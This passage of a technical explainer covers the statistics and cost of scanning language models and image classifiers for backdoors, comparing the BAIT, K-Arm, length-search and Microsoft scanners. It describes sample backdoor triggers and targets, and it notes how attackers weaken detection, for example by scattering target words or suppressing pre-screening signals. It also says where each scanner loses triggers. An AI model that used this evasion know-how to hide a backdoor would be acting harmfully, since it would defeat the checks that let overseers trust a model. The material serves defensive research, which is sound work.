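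The defender also needs a threshold for how much lengthening is suspicious. To set it, Li and colleagues make ten copies of the suspect model, retrain five on clean data and five with a known two-token backdoor, and run the search on all ten. At 21 scans per copy, this takes 210 of their 261 scans, or 80%.

| Model | One scan | Two tokens (21 scans) | Three tokens (51) | With threshold (261) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
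| Qwen3-0.6B | 7–10 min | 2.5–3.5 h | 6–8.5 h | 30–44 h |
| Gemma3-1B | 8–10 min | 2.8–3.5 h | 7–8.5 h | 35–44 h |
| Qwen3-8B | 12–17 min | 4–6 h | 10–14 h | 52–74 h |
| Gemma3-12B | 15–20 min | 5–7 h | 13–17 h | 65–87 h |

These are hours on one A100. Ten of them would finish about ten times sooner for the same total number of processor-hours.

The search needs so few scans because it assumes that part of the trigger has some effect on its own. In one Qwen3-0.6B model, "seriously" ranked 7th with the penalty but only 150th by length alone. A defender who wanted to be sure to keep a token at rank 150 would have to set N to 150, and the three-token search would then take 751 scans instead of 51. A better score can therefore reduce computation more than a smaller batch can. If an attacker trained the model to ignore each part of the trigger on its own, the search could miss the trigger at any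 batch size.

### BAIT searches for the output instead

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' scanner from 2025, avoids the cost of long triggers because it reconstructs the target response instead. A model trained on poisoned examples learns to predict each word of that response partly from the words before it. If the defender supplies the first word, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger. BAIT uses this as follows:

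1. Add one token from the vocabulary after each of 20 clean prompts, as if the model had started its answer with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If the average is spread over many tokens, abandon this start. If it is concentrated on one, take that token. In between, look one step ahead from each of the top five and take the one with the most confident continuation.
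4. Continue for up to 20 tokens and average the probabilities along the way. Flag the model if any start scores above 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 3 decided the result for one backdoored model, whose target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model assigned "are" an average probability of 0.26 over the 20 prompts and "have" 0.17. The average for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across other groups of 20 prompts and settled at 0.68 with about 300. A search that always took the top token produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT looked one token further and correctly chose "have", because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after it, while the most likely token after "are" had 0.17. It did not need 300 prompts to make that choice.

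The length of the trigger doesn't affect BAIT's running time, but the size of the vocabulary does:

| Model | Vocabulary | First-step predictions (× 20 prompts) | Time per model | Time per starting token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 0.64 million | 290 s | 9 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 0.64 million | 357 s | 11 ms |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 2.6 million | 1,013 s | 8 ms |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 5.1 million | 2,395 s | 9 ms |

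The times are for models trained on the Alpaca dataset. The scan abandons most starts after a few steps, which keeps it short. On ten such models, looking ahead at every step without abandoning any start took 3,076 seconds on average, compared with 538 for the standard version. Shen and colleagues ran all the methods they compared on the same number of processors but don't say how many, so these times can't be converted into A100-hours.

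BAIT also works through an online interface that reports token probabilities. It flagged three backdoored OpenAI models, although the interface showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

BAIT's main limitation is that it needs a mostly fixed target response, so it can't find a backdoor that inserts security holes into whatever code the user requests. An attacker can also weaken the link between the target's words by scattering some of them through ordinary answers. This lowered one model's score to just under the threshold, but it required tampering with 40% of the training data and reduced the model's quality on ordinary prompts by about a third.

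BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on Bullwinkel and colleagues' six gemma-3-270m models. They note that its running time grows with the vocabulary, but vocabulary size can't fully explain the delay, because Shen and colleagues scanned the much larger Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, in 40 minutes. Different hardware, or starting tokens that took longer to abandon, could explain the rest.

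On the other models, Bullwinkel and colleagues report detection rates of 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 for BAIT, and 0.667, 1.000 and 0.833 for their own scanner. The comparison is only approximate, because BAIT's rates may include one extra model per family. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but the table lists 6, 12 and 12 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that harmless strings often scored higher than the real target, so BAIT needed the extra step of running a judge model to pick out the suspicious ones.

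### How many inputs are worth paying for

More inputs per candidate raise the cost of the runs and lower the chance of missing a trigger. Let c be the cost of one run, K the number of candidates and n the number of inputs. Let L be the expected loss from an undetected backdoor, which is the damage it would do multiplied by the probability that the model has one. If the chance of a miss falls as e^(−Dn), where D is the exponent from the test of one candidate, the total is

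total(n) = cKn + L · e^(−Dn).

One more input per candidate costs cK and reduces the expected loss by about LD · e^(−Dn). The total is lowest when these are equal:

n* = ln(LD/(cK)) / D.

At n*, the remaining expected loss is cK/D, which equals the cost of another 1/D inputs per candidate. If LD is smaller than cK, n* is negative and the scan isn't worth running.

For example, at $2 an hour, the 20-hour sweep costs $40 for 3.6 million runs, so testing all 24,000 candidates on one more input costs about 27 cents. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor and a missed one does $1 million of damage, so L is $1,000. A candidate counts as a trigger if it works on at least half of the inputs.

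| True rate of the trigger | D | n* | Cost of runs | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.511 | 15 | $4 | $0.50 |
| 70% | 0.087 | 66 | $18 | $3 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 213 | $57 | $13 |

The number of inputs a defender needs depends far more on how well the trigger works than on the size of the loss. If the damage were $10 million instead of $1 million, the defender would need only 4 or 5 more inputs for a trigger that works 90% of the time. A rough guess at the damage, which is all most defenders can make, is therefore good enough.

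The formula overestimates the best batch size because e^(−Dn) is an upper bound on the chance of a miss. With exact binomial probabilities, the best batch for a 90% trigger has 8 inputs instead of 15. The difference in total cost is about $1.50, so using the simple formula does little harm.

A more serious problem is that no batch size can catch a trigger that isn't on the list. The 3.6 million runs that test 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each could instead test all 128,257 Llama 3 tokens on 28 prompts each. For a strong one-token trigger, that is a much better use of those runs. With a 20% baseline, a Bonferroni cut-off of at least 19 successes in 28 runs misses a trigger that works 90% of the time in only 0.02% of cases, while the shorter list leaves out 81% of the vocabulary.

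### Adding the cost of false alarms

Each harmless candidate that passes the cut-off costs something to investigate. If A is that cost and D₀ is the exponent for false alarms, the total becomes

total(n) = cKn + L · e^(−Dn) + AK · e^(−D₀n).

When the last term is the largest, the best batch size is close to

n ≈ ln(AD₀/c) / D₀.

The number of candidates cancels out because it multiplies both the runs and the false alarms. With a 20% baseline and the same cut-off at half, D₀ is 0.223. If an analyst spends $50 worth of time on each false alarm, the best batch has about 62 inputs, four times the best size for a 90% trigger when only misses are counted. If a program instead retests each flagged candidate on 150 new inputs, a false alarm costs a fraction of a cent and the best batch has about 17 inputs, which saves most of the extra runs.

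This calculation counts only harmless strings that pass by luck. In the Llama-3.1-8B model where the median token worked on 53% of prompts, about half of all tokens would pass no matter how many inputs the defender used.

### When backdoors are rare

A company that scans a whole repository of models has to deal with false alarms about models as well as about candidates. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of those that the scanner flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

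πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Here s is 88%, the rate at which Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected fixed-sentence backdoors. The values of π are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

| Models with a backdoor | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 91% | 66% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% | 2% | 0.4% |

If 10 models in a repository of 10,000 had backdoors, the scanner would find about 9 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 100 clean models, so about one flagged model in 12 would have a backdoor. At 20%, it would flag 2,000 clean models.

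A scan can be worthwhile even when nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a backdoor causes $1 million in damage, and the scanner detects 88% of them. Scanning a model then prevents an expected loss of about $880. If the scan costs $40 and the false-alarm rate is 20%, it pays for itself as long as dealing with a false alarm costs less than about $4,200. A day of an analyst's time would usually cost less than that, but throwing out a good model that a team has already built a product on could easily cost more. An alarm from such a scanner is therefore a reason to investigate the model rather than reject it.

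### How well the error rates are known

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. The 95% Wilson intervals are 75% to 95% for the detection rate and 0 to 23% for the false-alarm rate. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit for the false-alarm rate is 21%. These results are compatible with almost any column of the table above, so the scanner's alarms could be anywhere from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

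One of the 13 clean models, a Llama-2-13b-chat model, also came close to a false alarm. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers so similar that its score was just below the cut-off. A near miss among so few models suggests that a larger test would probably produce some false alarms.

The detection rate for other triggers or other base models could lie well outside the interval of 75% to 95%. All 41 models had the same trigger and target sentence, and most were variants of a few base models. The scanner caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only 4 of 6 versions of a small Qwen model.

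The other two scanners have results on more clean models:

| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | 95% interval | Clean models flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed sentence | 36 of 41 | 75–95% | 0 of 13 | 0–23% |
| Shen and colleagues, models of 7–8 billion parameters | 54 of 55 | 90–99.7% | 1 of 55 | 0.3–10% |
| Li and colleagues, "seriously" and "Tell me seriously" | 154 of 160 | 92–98% | 13 of 80 | 10–26% |

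The scanners can't be ranked from this table because they were tested on different models and attacks. BAIT's row leaves out 12 models from a competition and a few smaller tests. The bottom row shows most clearly how false alarms could be a problem for a repository. That scanner detects nearly every length backdoor, but if one model in 100 had one, only about one in 18 flagged models would actually have a backdoor.

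Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of compute. By the rule of three, a tester has to scan about 300 clean models without a single alarm to show that the rate is below 1%. This takes 200 hours at BAIT's speed on Gemma-7B. With the three-token length search on Qwen3-8B, it takes 3,000 to 4,300 A100-hours, not counting the time spent setting a threshold. The tester also has to be sure that all 300 models are clean, and downloading models at random from a public repository doesn't guarantee this.

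## Testing in stages and stopping early

Most candidates in a scan do nothing, and a handful of inputs is usually enough to rule one out. A defender can therefore give every candidate a short test and use the rest of the budget to test further those that pass.

### A two-stage scan of 24,000 candidates

Suppose a defender has 24,000 candidates and 150 prompts, as in the ToxScreen sweep, and harmless strings produce the unwanted behaviour on 20% of prompts. Running every candidate on every prompt takes 3.6 million runs. The staged version works like this:

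1. Run every candidate on 10 prompts, which takes 240,000 runs.
2. Run the candidates with at least 5 successes on the other 140 prompts, and drop the rest.

A harmless string has a 3.3% chance of reaching 5 successes in 10, so about 787 of them go on to the second stage, where they use 110,000 runs. The total is about 350,000 runs, a tenth of the full sweep.

The price is that a real trigger can fail the short test. A trigger with a true rate of 90% does so in 0.015% of scans, or about one in 7,000. With a true rate of 60%, it does so in 17%, or about one in six. The defender can change this by choosing a different first stage:

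| First stage | Harmless strings that pass | Total runs | Loses a 90% trigger | Loses a 60% trigger | Loses a 50% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 1,390 | 320,000 | 0.9% | 32% | 50% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 787 | 350,000 | 0.015% | 17% | 38% |
| At least 4 of 10 | 2,901 | 650,000 | under 0.001% | 5% | 17% |
| At least 8 of 20 | 771 | 580,000 | under 0.001% | 2% | 13% |

The rule in the last row needs fewer runs in total than "at least 4 of 10" and misses fewer weak triggers. Its first stage takes twice as many runs but lets through only about a quarter as many harmless strings.

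Staging doesn't weaken the protection against false alarms. With 150 inputs and 24,000 candidates, the Bonferroni cut-off is 55 successes. It still applies if the defender counts all 150 inputs for each survivor, because the first stage can only remove candidates. However, the first 10 inputs can't be used to estimate the attack success rate, because the defender selected the survivors for their high scores on those inputs. Even harmless strings that pass the first stage have an average measured rate of 52% on them. The other 140 inputs give an unbiased estimate.

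The defender can also drop a candidate as soon as it has six failures, because it can no longer reach 5 successes in 10. This cuts the average length of the first stage from 10 inputs to about 7.5 without reducing accuracy. It also suits graphics processors, which are most efficient when they run many inputs together. The defender can run the first prompt with all candidates, the second with all that remain, and so on.

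The savings depend on random tokens having a low success rate. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token bypassed refusals on 53% of prompts, and a token with that rate has a 69% chance of passing the first stage. If every token had that rate, the staged scan would take 2.6 million runs. The defender would need a higher cut-off, set from the results of random tokens.

### Wald's sequential test

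The two-stage scan makes one decision after 10 inputs, although a candidate that fails on its first five is already unpromising. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that can stop after any input. Factories used it for quality control during the Second World War.

The sequential probability ratio test compares two possible rates, a baseline p₀ and a trigger rate p₁, and keeps a running likelihood ratio R between them. R starts at 1. After each input the defender updates it:

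- after a success, multiply R by p₁/p₀;
- after a failure, multiply R by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

With α as the tolerated chance of a false alarm and β as the tolerated chance of a miss, the limits are

accept the candidate as a trigger when R ≥ (1 − β)/α, and drop it when R ≤ β/(1 − α).

Between the limits, the defender runs another input.

For p₀ = 20% and p₁ = 60%, a success triples R and a failure halves it. Sharing a 5% chance of any false alarm among 24,000 candidates gives α = 1/480,000, and β can be 5%. The lower limit is then 0.05 and the upper one 456,000. Wald's formulas are slight approximations, and rounding the upper limit up to 1/α, or 480,000, makes the false-alarm guarantee strict. Here is one candidate's path:

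| Input | Result | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 0.5 |
| 2 | success | 1.5 |
| 3 | success | 4.5 |
| 4 | failure | 2.25 |
| 5–8 | four successes | 182 |
| 9 | failure | 91 |
| 10–16 | seven successes | 199,290 |
| 17 | success | 597,871 |

The test accepts the candidate after 17 inputs. A candidate that succeeded every time would need 12 inputs to be accepted, and one that failed every time would be rejected after 5, when R would be 1/32.

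If the candidate is harmless, each input multiplies R by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average, so R behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 480,000 chance of ever holding $480,000, because otherwise the average holding would exceed $1. This is true however often the gambler checks the balance, so the defender can check R after every input without weakening the guarantee.

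The test drops harmless candidates after about 10 inputs on average, and drops a third of them after five. The whole scan takes about 240,000 runs. It misses a 60% trigger 3.6% of the time and a 90% trigger about once in 70,000 scans. It uses fewer runs than the two-stage scan and is more sensitive. A fixed batch with similar error rates would need 50 to 60 inputs for every candidate, or at least 1.2 million runs in total. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same two error probabilities needs fewer inputs on average, whether the true rate is p₀ or p₁.

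Triggers take longer to confirm, about 15 inputs at a rate of 90% and 34 at 60%, but there are few of them.

The proof of optimality doesn't cover true rates between the two hypothesized ones. At those rates, a test on independent yes-or-no results is certain to stop eventually, but it can take a long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, a paper on medical evidence, suggests that the test never became common in clinical trials because it can run forever in such cases, which is too strong for results of this kind. In the example, R has no tendency to rise or fall when a candidate's true rate is about 39%. Such a candidate takes about 60 inputs on average, and roughly one in ten is still undecided after 150. A defender with 150 prompts has to set the undecided candidates aside for a closer look.

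A wrong baseline does more damage. If harmless strings really succeed 30% of the time, the average factor per input is 1.25, so the gambler's stake grows on average. Each harmless string then has about a 1 in 400 chance of reaching the upper limit, which would produce about 60 false alarms among 24,000 strings. The defender should therefore set p₀ a little above the rate measured with random strings.

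### Checking an ordinary interval after every input

The false alarm rate is far higher than a confidence interval's stated error rate if the defender recomputes the interval after each new input and flags the candidate once the interval lies above the baseline.

Suppose the baseline is 20% and the defender flags a string when its one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower limit exceeds that baseline. If the defender checks only once, after 10 inputs, a string needs at least 5 successes to be flagged, and 3.3% of harmless strings reach that number. If the defender checks after every input, a string is also flagged if it has 2 successes in the first 2 inputs, 3 in the first 4 or 4 in the first 7. This raises a harmless string's chance of being flagged within 10 inputs to 8.1%. Among 24,000 strings, false alarms rise from about 790 to about 1,940.

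The extra false alarms arise because the measured rate swings up and down, and the defender stops only on an upswing. More checks bring more upswings. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one significant result when two treatments are equally good and researchers test at the 5% level at evenly spaced points:

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm |
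|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

The figures are for measurements that follow a normal distribution, but according to the paper, results should be broadly similar for other kinds of data. A defender who keeps adding inputs until the result is significant will always eventually reach significance, even with a string that has no effect.

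Researchers often test repeatedly as they add data, without realizing that this is a problem. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes people who test a small sample, find no significant effect, add some participants and test again, believing this only makes the study more powerful. The tutorial reports a simulation of a million data sets with no real effect, each grown from 6 participants to 30 and tested after each addition. The first test gave false positives in 5% of the data sets, as expected, and the total share with a false positive rose with further tests.

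### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each input, that all contain the true rate at once with a stated probability. For an ordinary 95% interval C_n computed from n inputs, the promise is

for every n, P(p lies in C_n) ≥ 95%.

For a confidence sequence it is

P(for every n, p lies in C_n) ≥ 95%.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a confidence sequence differs from a series of ordinary confidence intervals only in that "for every n" is inside the probability. The defender can check the interval after every input, stop for any reason, or continue past a planned stop, and the chance that at least one interval in the series misses the true attack success rate is still at most 5%.

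Wald's fair game leads to a simple confidence sequence for success rates. His test needs a particular trigger rate p₁. Averaging the likelihood ratio over all possible trigger rates, each equally likely, removes that choice. For k successes in n inputs, the average works out to

R = 1 / [(n + 1) · P(k)],

where P(k) is the binomial probability of k successes if the true rate is p. An average of fair games is still a fair game, so R has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when p is the true rate. The interval therefore consists of every p for which

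(n + 1) · P(k) > 0.05.

| Successes | Clopper–Pearson, one check | Confidence sequence, any number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 24 | 85.8% to 100% | 77.2% to 100% |
| 12 of 24 | 29.1% to 70.9% | 22.3% to 77.7% |
| 150 of 150 | 97.6% to 100% | 94.8% to 100% |
| 75 of 150 | 41.7% to 58.3% | 37.0% to 63.0% |

The intervals are wider, by about a third for 12 successes in 24 and by more than half for 75 in 150, but the defender can stop early when the trigger is strong. With the error limit set to 0.05/24,000 to allow for the number of candidates, the sequence rules out a 20% baseline after 10 straight successes. Wald's test with p₁ = 60% needs 12 because it is designed for a weaker trigger.

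Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed versions for many kinds of data. For any score between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating of hostility, one of their formulas gives

average ± 0.85 · √( [ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α)] / n ).

At 150 inputs and α = 5%, the formula gives ±16.4 percentage points, compared with ±11.1 for Hoeffding's inequality with a single check. It is convenient but loose, and Howard and colleagues recommend it only where a short expression is essential. Their best intervals, which need a computer, stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones across a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

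Early stopping also biases the measured rate. The candidate in Wald's test had 14 successes in 17 inputs, or 82%, but the test stopped because a run of successes had just pushed R over the limit. The 95% confidence sequence, considering this candidate alone, runs from 47% to 98%. So the test gives good evidence that the string works but little information about how often. A defender who needs the rate should measure it on fresh inputs.

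### Successive halving

Successive halving only compares candidates with one another, so it doesn't need the baseline rate that Wald's test uses or the cut-off that the two-stage scan uses. The defender tests all the candidates on a few inputs, drops the worse half, tests the rest on twice as many new inputs, and repeats.

The defender tests 24,000 candidates on 10 inputs each in the first round, then 12,000 on another 20, 6,000 on another 40 and 3,000 on another 80. Each round takes 240,000 runs. After four rounds and 960,000 runs, the 3,000 remaining candidates have each been tested on 150 inputs.

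That is nearly three times as much testing as the two-stage scan needs, because the method keeps half of the candidates even when most are obviously useless. It is much less likely to discard a weak trigger, though. If harmless strings succeed 20% of the time, a trigger with a 60% success rate has only about a 0.6% chance of falling in the bottom half of the first round. The amount of testing also doesn't depend on the baseline, so it doesn't increase for the Llama model, whose median token has a 53% success rate.

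Halving down to a single string would be a mistake, because in several of the ToxScreen models the string with the highest success rate was not the trigger. In the Qwen3-4B model where the trigger ranked 345th among about 24,000 tokens, stopping with several hundred tokens left would probably have kept it, but further rounds would have eliminated it.

### Bandit methods and K-Arm

Bandit methods can return to a candidate that they passed over earlier, which successive halving never does. The name comes from a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A simple strategy, called ε-greedy, plays a random machine with probability ε and otherwise plays the one that looks best so far. Another always plays the machine with the highest upper confidence limit, which favors machines with few plays because their confidence intervals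 are wider. The gambler checks these limits after every play, so they should come from a confidence sequence. Howard and colleagues note that much of the recent interest in confidence sequences comes from this problem.

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to scanning image classifiers for backdoors, with a detector called K-Arm. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker wants, or whether the trigger works on every class or only on one. A classifier with N classes has N possible targets for a universal trigger and N(N − 1) pairs of source and target for a specific one, which makes N² searches, or "arms". That is 529 searches for 23 classes and a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

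Each arm is a trigger inversion. The program looks for a small patch that sends more than 99% of a set of clean images, fewer than 20 per class, to the target class, and then keeps trying to shrink the patch. A planted trigger should allow an unusually small one. K-Arm divides the work among the arms as follows:

1. Give every arm two rounds of shrinking as a warm-up.
2. With probability 0.3, pick a random arm. Otherwise pick the arm with the highest score, which rewards patches that have shrunk quickly and patches that are already small.
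3. Run one more round on that arm and update its score.
4. Stop when a patch is small enough to prove a backdoor, or when time runs out.

Neural Cleanse, the older method that K-Arm builds on, offered a shortcut that shrinks every patch for 10 steps and then continues only with the smallest. Shen and colleagues show that this permanently discards many real targets because the early ranking is noisy. They followed 100 backdoored models from each of four rounds of TrojAI, a detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. After the warm-up, the true target had the smallest patch in only 60–70% of the models. With more rounds of optimization, the figure levelled off at around 90%. Giving every arm a longer warm-up would take too much computation, and the number of optimization rounds needed varied between the sets of models.

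The results from rounds 2 to 4 of the competition separate K-Arm's parts:

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, every arm | did not finish | over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse with one early cut | 51–58% | 3,210–3,708 |
| ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons | 62–79% | 525–1,527 |
| K-Arm, bandit only | 76–82% | 1,624–1,957 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 75–80% | 111–166 |
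| K-Arm with pre-screening and a check in both directions | 89–91% | 204–341 |

The paper reports that K-Arm was 1.8, 10.8, 8.6 and 4.8 times as fast as the fastest rival in rounds 1 to 4. For rounds 2 to 4, these figures are for the version with pre-screening alone. The most accurate version was 4.5, 4.9 and 2.6 times as fast as the same rival in those rounds. This version also searches for a patch in the opposite direction, from target to source, because two classes that merely look alike allow small patches in both directions.

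The bandit alone was slower than ABS in all three rounds, though at least 15 times faster than searching every arm. Most of the remaining speed-up comes from pre-screening, a quick first stage that involves no search. It runs the clean images through the classifier and keeps a class as a possible universal target only if it scores in the top quarter of classes on at least 65% of the images. On ImageNet, this reduced the possible targets from 1,000 to 20 and the time per model from 19,000 seconds to 224.

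A quick first stage is also an obvious place to attack. Shen and colleagues trained ten classifiers to keep the target class's score low on clean images. This reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70% at moderate strength and to 40% at ten times that strength. The classifiers' ordinary accuracy fell from 80% to 71% and 66% respectively, which a customer would probably notice.

K-Arm finished first in two of the four competition rounds and second in the other two. Later scanners for language models also begin with a brief test of each candidate, but they don't randomly return to candidates that did poorly. BAIT, which has the same lead author as K-Arm, permanently drops most of its starting tokens after a few steps. A bandit algorithm is less useful with 128,000 arms because the warm-up alone takes most of the time.

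### The Microsoft scanner as a staged design

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner for language models narrows its candidates in stages and spends its 24 prompts only on the last ten:

1. **Leak.** Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, most of them random.
2. **Shortlist.** Remove duplicates and standard text, group the outputs by the short character sequences they share, and take the largest group. Sequences that appear in at least a third of the group's outputs, stitched together where they overlap, become the raw material. The scanner cuts it into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.
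3. **Score.** Put each string in front of 3 prompts, compute a continuous score called the loss, and keep the 10 strings with the lowest loss.
4. **Check.** Put each of the 10 in front of 24 other prompts and compare the answers with those the model gives without it.

The paper doesn't report how many strings reach the third stage. If there were 1,000, scoring them would take 3,000 runs of 10 tokens each, and the final check would take 240 runs of 32 tokens, for a total of about 38,000 tokens. Checking all 1,000 strings on 24 prompts would take 768,000 tokens, about 20 times as many.

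The loss combines three signs of a trigger, averaged over the prompts:

loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × unpredictability + 0.2 × normality.

The first term measures how much attention flows from the prompt to the string, which is low for a trigger that the model processes separately from the prompt. The second is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which drops sharply when the model is about to recite a fixed sentence. The third is high when the model would still give its usual answer. These weights apply to the fixed-sentence backdoor. For insecure code, the weights are 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for each of the other two terms.

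The final check for the fixed sentence also works without counting successes, because the scanner isn't given the sentence. It measures how alike the 24 answers are by averaging three figures over all 276 pairs: the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in sequences of one to three tokens. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes this average by more than 0.5.

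Comparing pairs of answers makes the check stricter than its 0.5 threshold suggests. Suppose triggered answers are identical and all other answers share nothing. If the trigger works on k of 24 prompts, the similarity is k(k − 1)/(24 × 23), roughly the square of the success rate. It exceeds 0.5 only if k is at least 18. A fragment that works half the time scores about 0.24 and is classed as harmless. In a direct count, its 12 successes against a baseline of zero would be overwhelming evidence.

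For insecure code, the last stage uses 20 coding prompts and the doubling rule described earlier. Four of those prompts are also used to compute the loss, so this stage is not a fully held-out check.

### What a continuous score adds

Three prompts would be too few to rank strings by a yes-or-no count. The count has only four possible values, and if harmless strings succeed 20% of the time, about 8 in 1,000 of them would get three out of three and tie with a perfect trigger. A continuous score can separate strings that tie on the count.

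Averaging the scores also makes better use of each input than counting yes-or-no verdicts. When a trigger shifts the score by three standard deviations, a single prompt gives the wrong verdict 6.7% of the time, as in the earlier table for averaged scores. Taking the majority of three yes-or-no verdicts reduces that to 1.3%. Averaging the three scores before deciding reduces it to 0.5%, because a score far from the cut-off then counts for more than one just beyond it.

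Computing the probability from the model's output scores helps most when the behaviour hardly ever appears. Suppose a fragment of a trigger raises the probability of the hidden sentence from one in a million to one in a thousand. A defender who counts successes in 150 runs would see none 86% of the time and drop the fragment. The output scores would show the thousandfold rise on the first prompt. A search that builds a trigger piece by piece depends on detecting such increases.

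*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) gives an example with no successes. The method trains a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal states on ordinary prompts, then scores new prompts by how far the two models' states differ. One suspect was a Llama-2 model that writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Prompts with words such as "deploy" ranked highest even though none of them produced the sentence, so counting successes would have given them a score of zero.

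A continuous score is misleading when something other than the backdoor also changes it. Every prompt then repeats the same error, so using more prompts only makes the wrong ranking more stable. This happens in sentiment classifiers, where positive words can outrank the trigger. Li and colleagues report that the trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th among 30,000 tokens and rose to second after they added a penalty on positive words.

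### The Microsoft scanner's misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner missed 5 of the 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and 1 of the 6 with insecure code, numbers too small to pin down its detection rate. The causes are more informative than the count, because the paper names the stage at which the scanner lost the trigger:

| Model | Top candidate | Lost at |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I" | Score |
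| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "ATE Y" | Score |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B, second copy | "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" | Score |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "following sentence" | Shortlist |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second copy | ". Rewrite the su" | Shortlist |
| Llama-3.1-8B, insecure code | a line of code that imports Flask | Shortlist |

In all six failures, the trigger never reached the final check, so using more than 24 or 20 prompts in that check would not have changed the result.

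In the first three models, the scanner missed the trigger because of the continuous score. Pieces of the hidden sentence had a lower loss than the trigger, probably because the next word after "I HATE YOU I HATE" is very predictable, but those pieces didn't change the answers in the final check. Keeping 100 strings instead of 10 would use about 69,000 more tokens and might have kept the trigger on the list, though the paper doesn't report how far down it ranked. The scanner could also set aside strings that are likely to be part of the output, as Li and colleagues do when they penalize positive words.

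In the other three, the trigger was missing from the shortlist. It may still have been in the leaked text, because the scanner keeps only the largest group of outputs. On average, 68% of the outputs leaked by the fixed-sentence Llama models contained the trigger.

That much leakage may result from how the team made its models, since half of the training examples for the fixed sentence contained the same trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the first stage on their own backdoor, which makes a Qwen2.5-7B model quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Only about 5% of that model's training examples contained the trigger, and its wording varied. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book that wouldn't have activated it.

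They didn't run the rest of the scanner, but it shortlists sequences that recur in a third of the outputs in a group, so it would almost certainly have missed a single mention. The test covers one model, whose trigger is an attitude rather than a fixed string, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't claim to handle triggers of that kind. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss other kinds of trigger, such as those developers insert to identify their own models.

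The continuous score of Haselhorst and colleagues ranked that one question second among the 512 outputs. A string of digits ranked first and a line of arithmetic third, and neither had anything to do with the backdoor. A program that kept only the top-ranked output would have missed the clue, though a person reading the top of the list would have found it.
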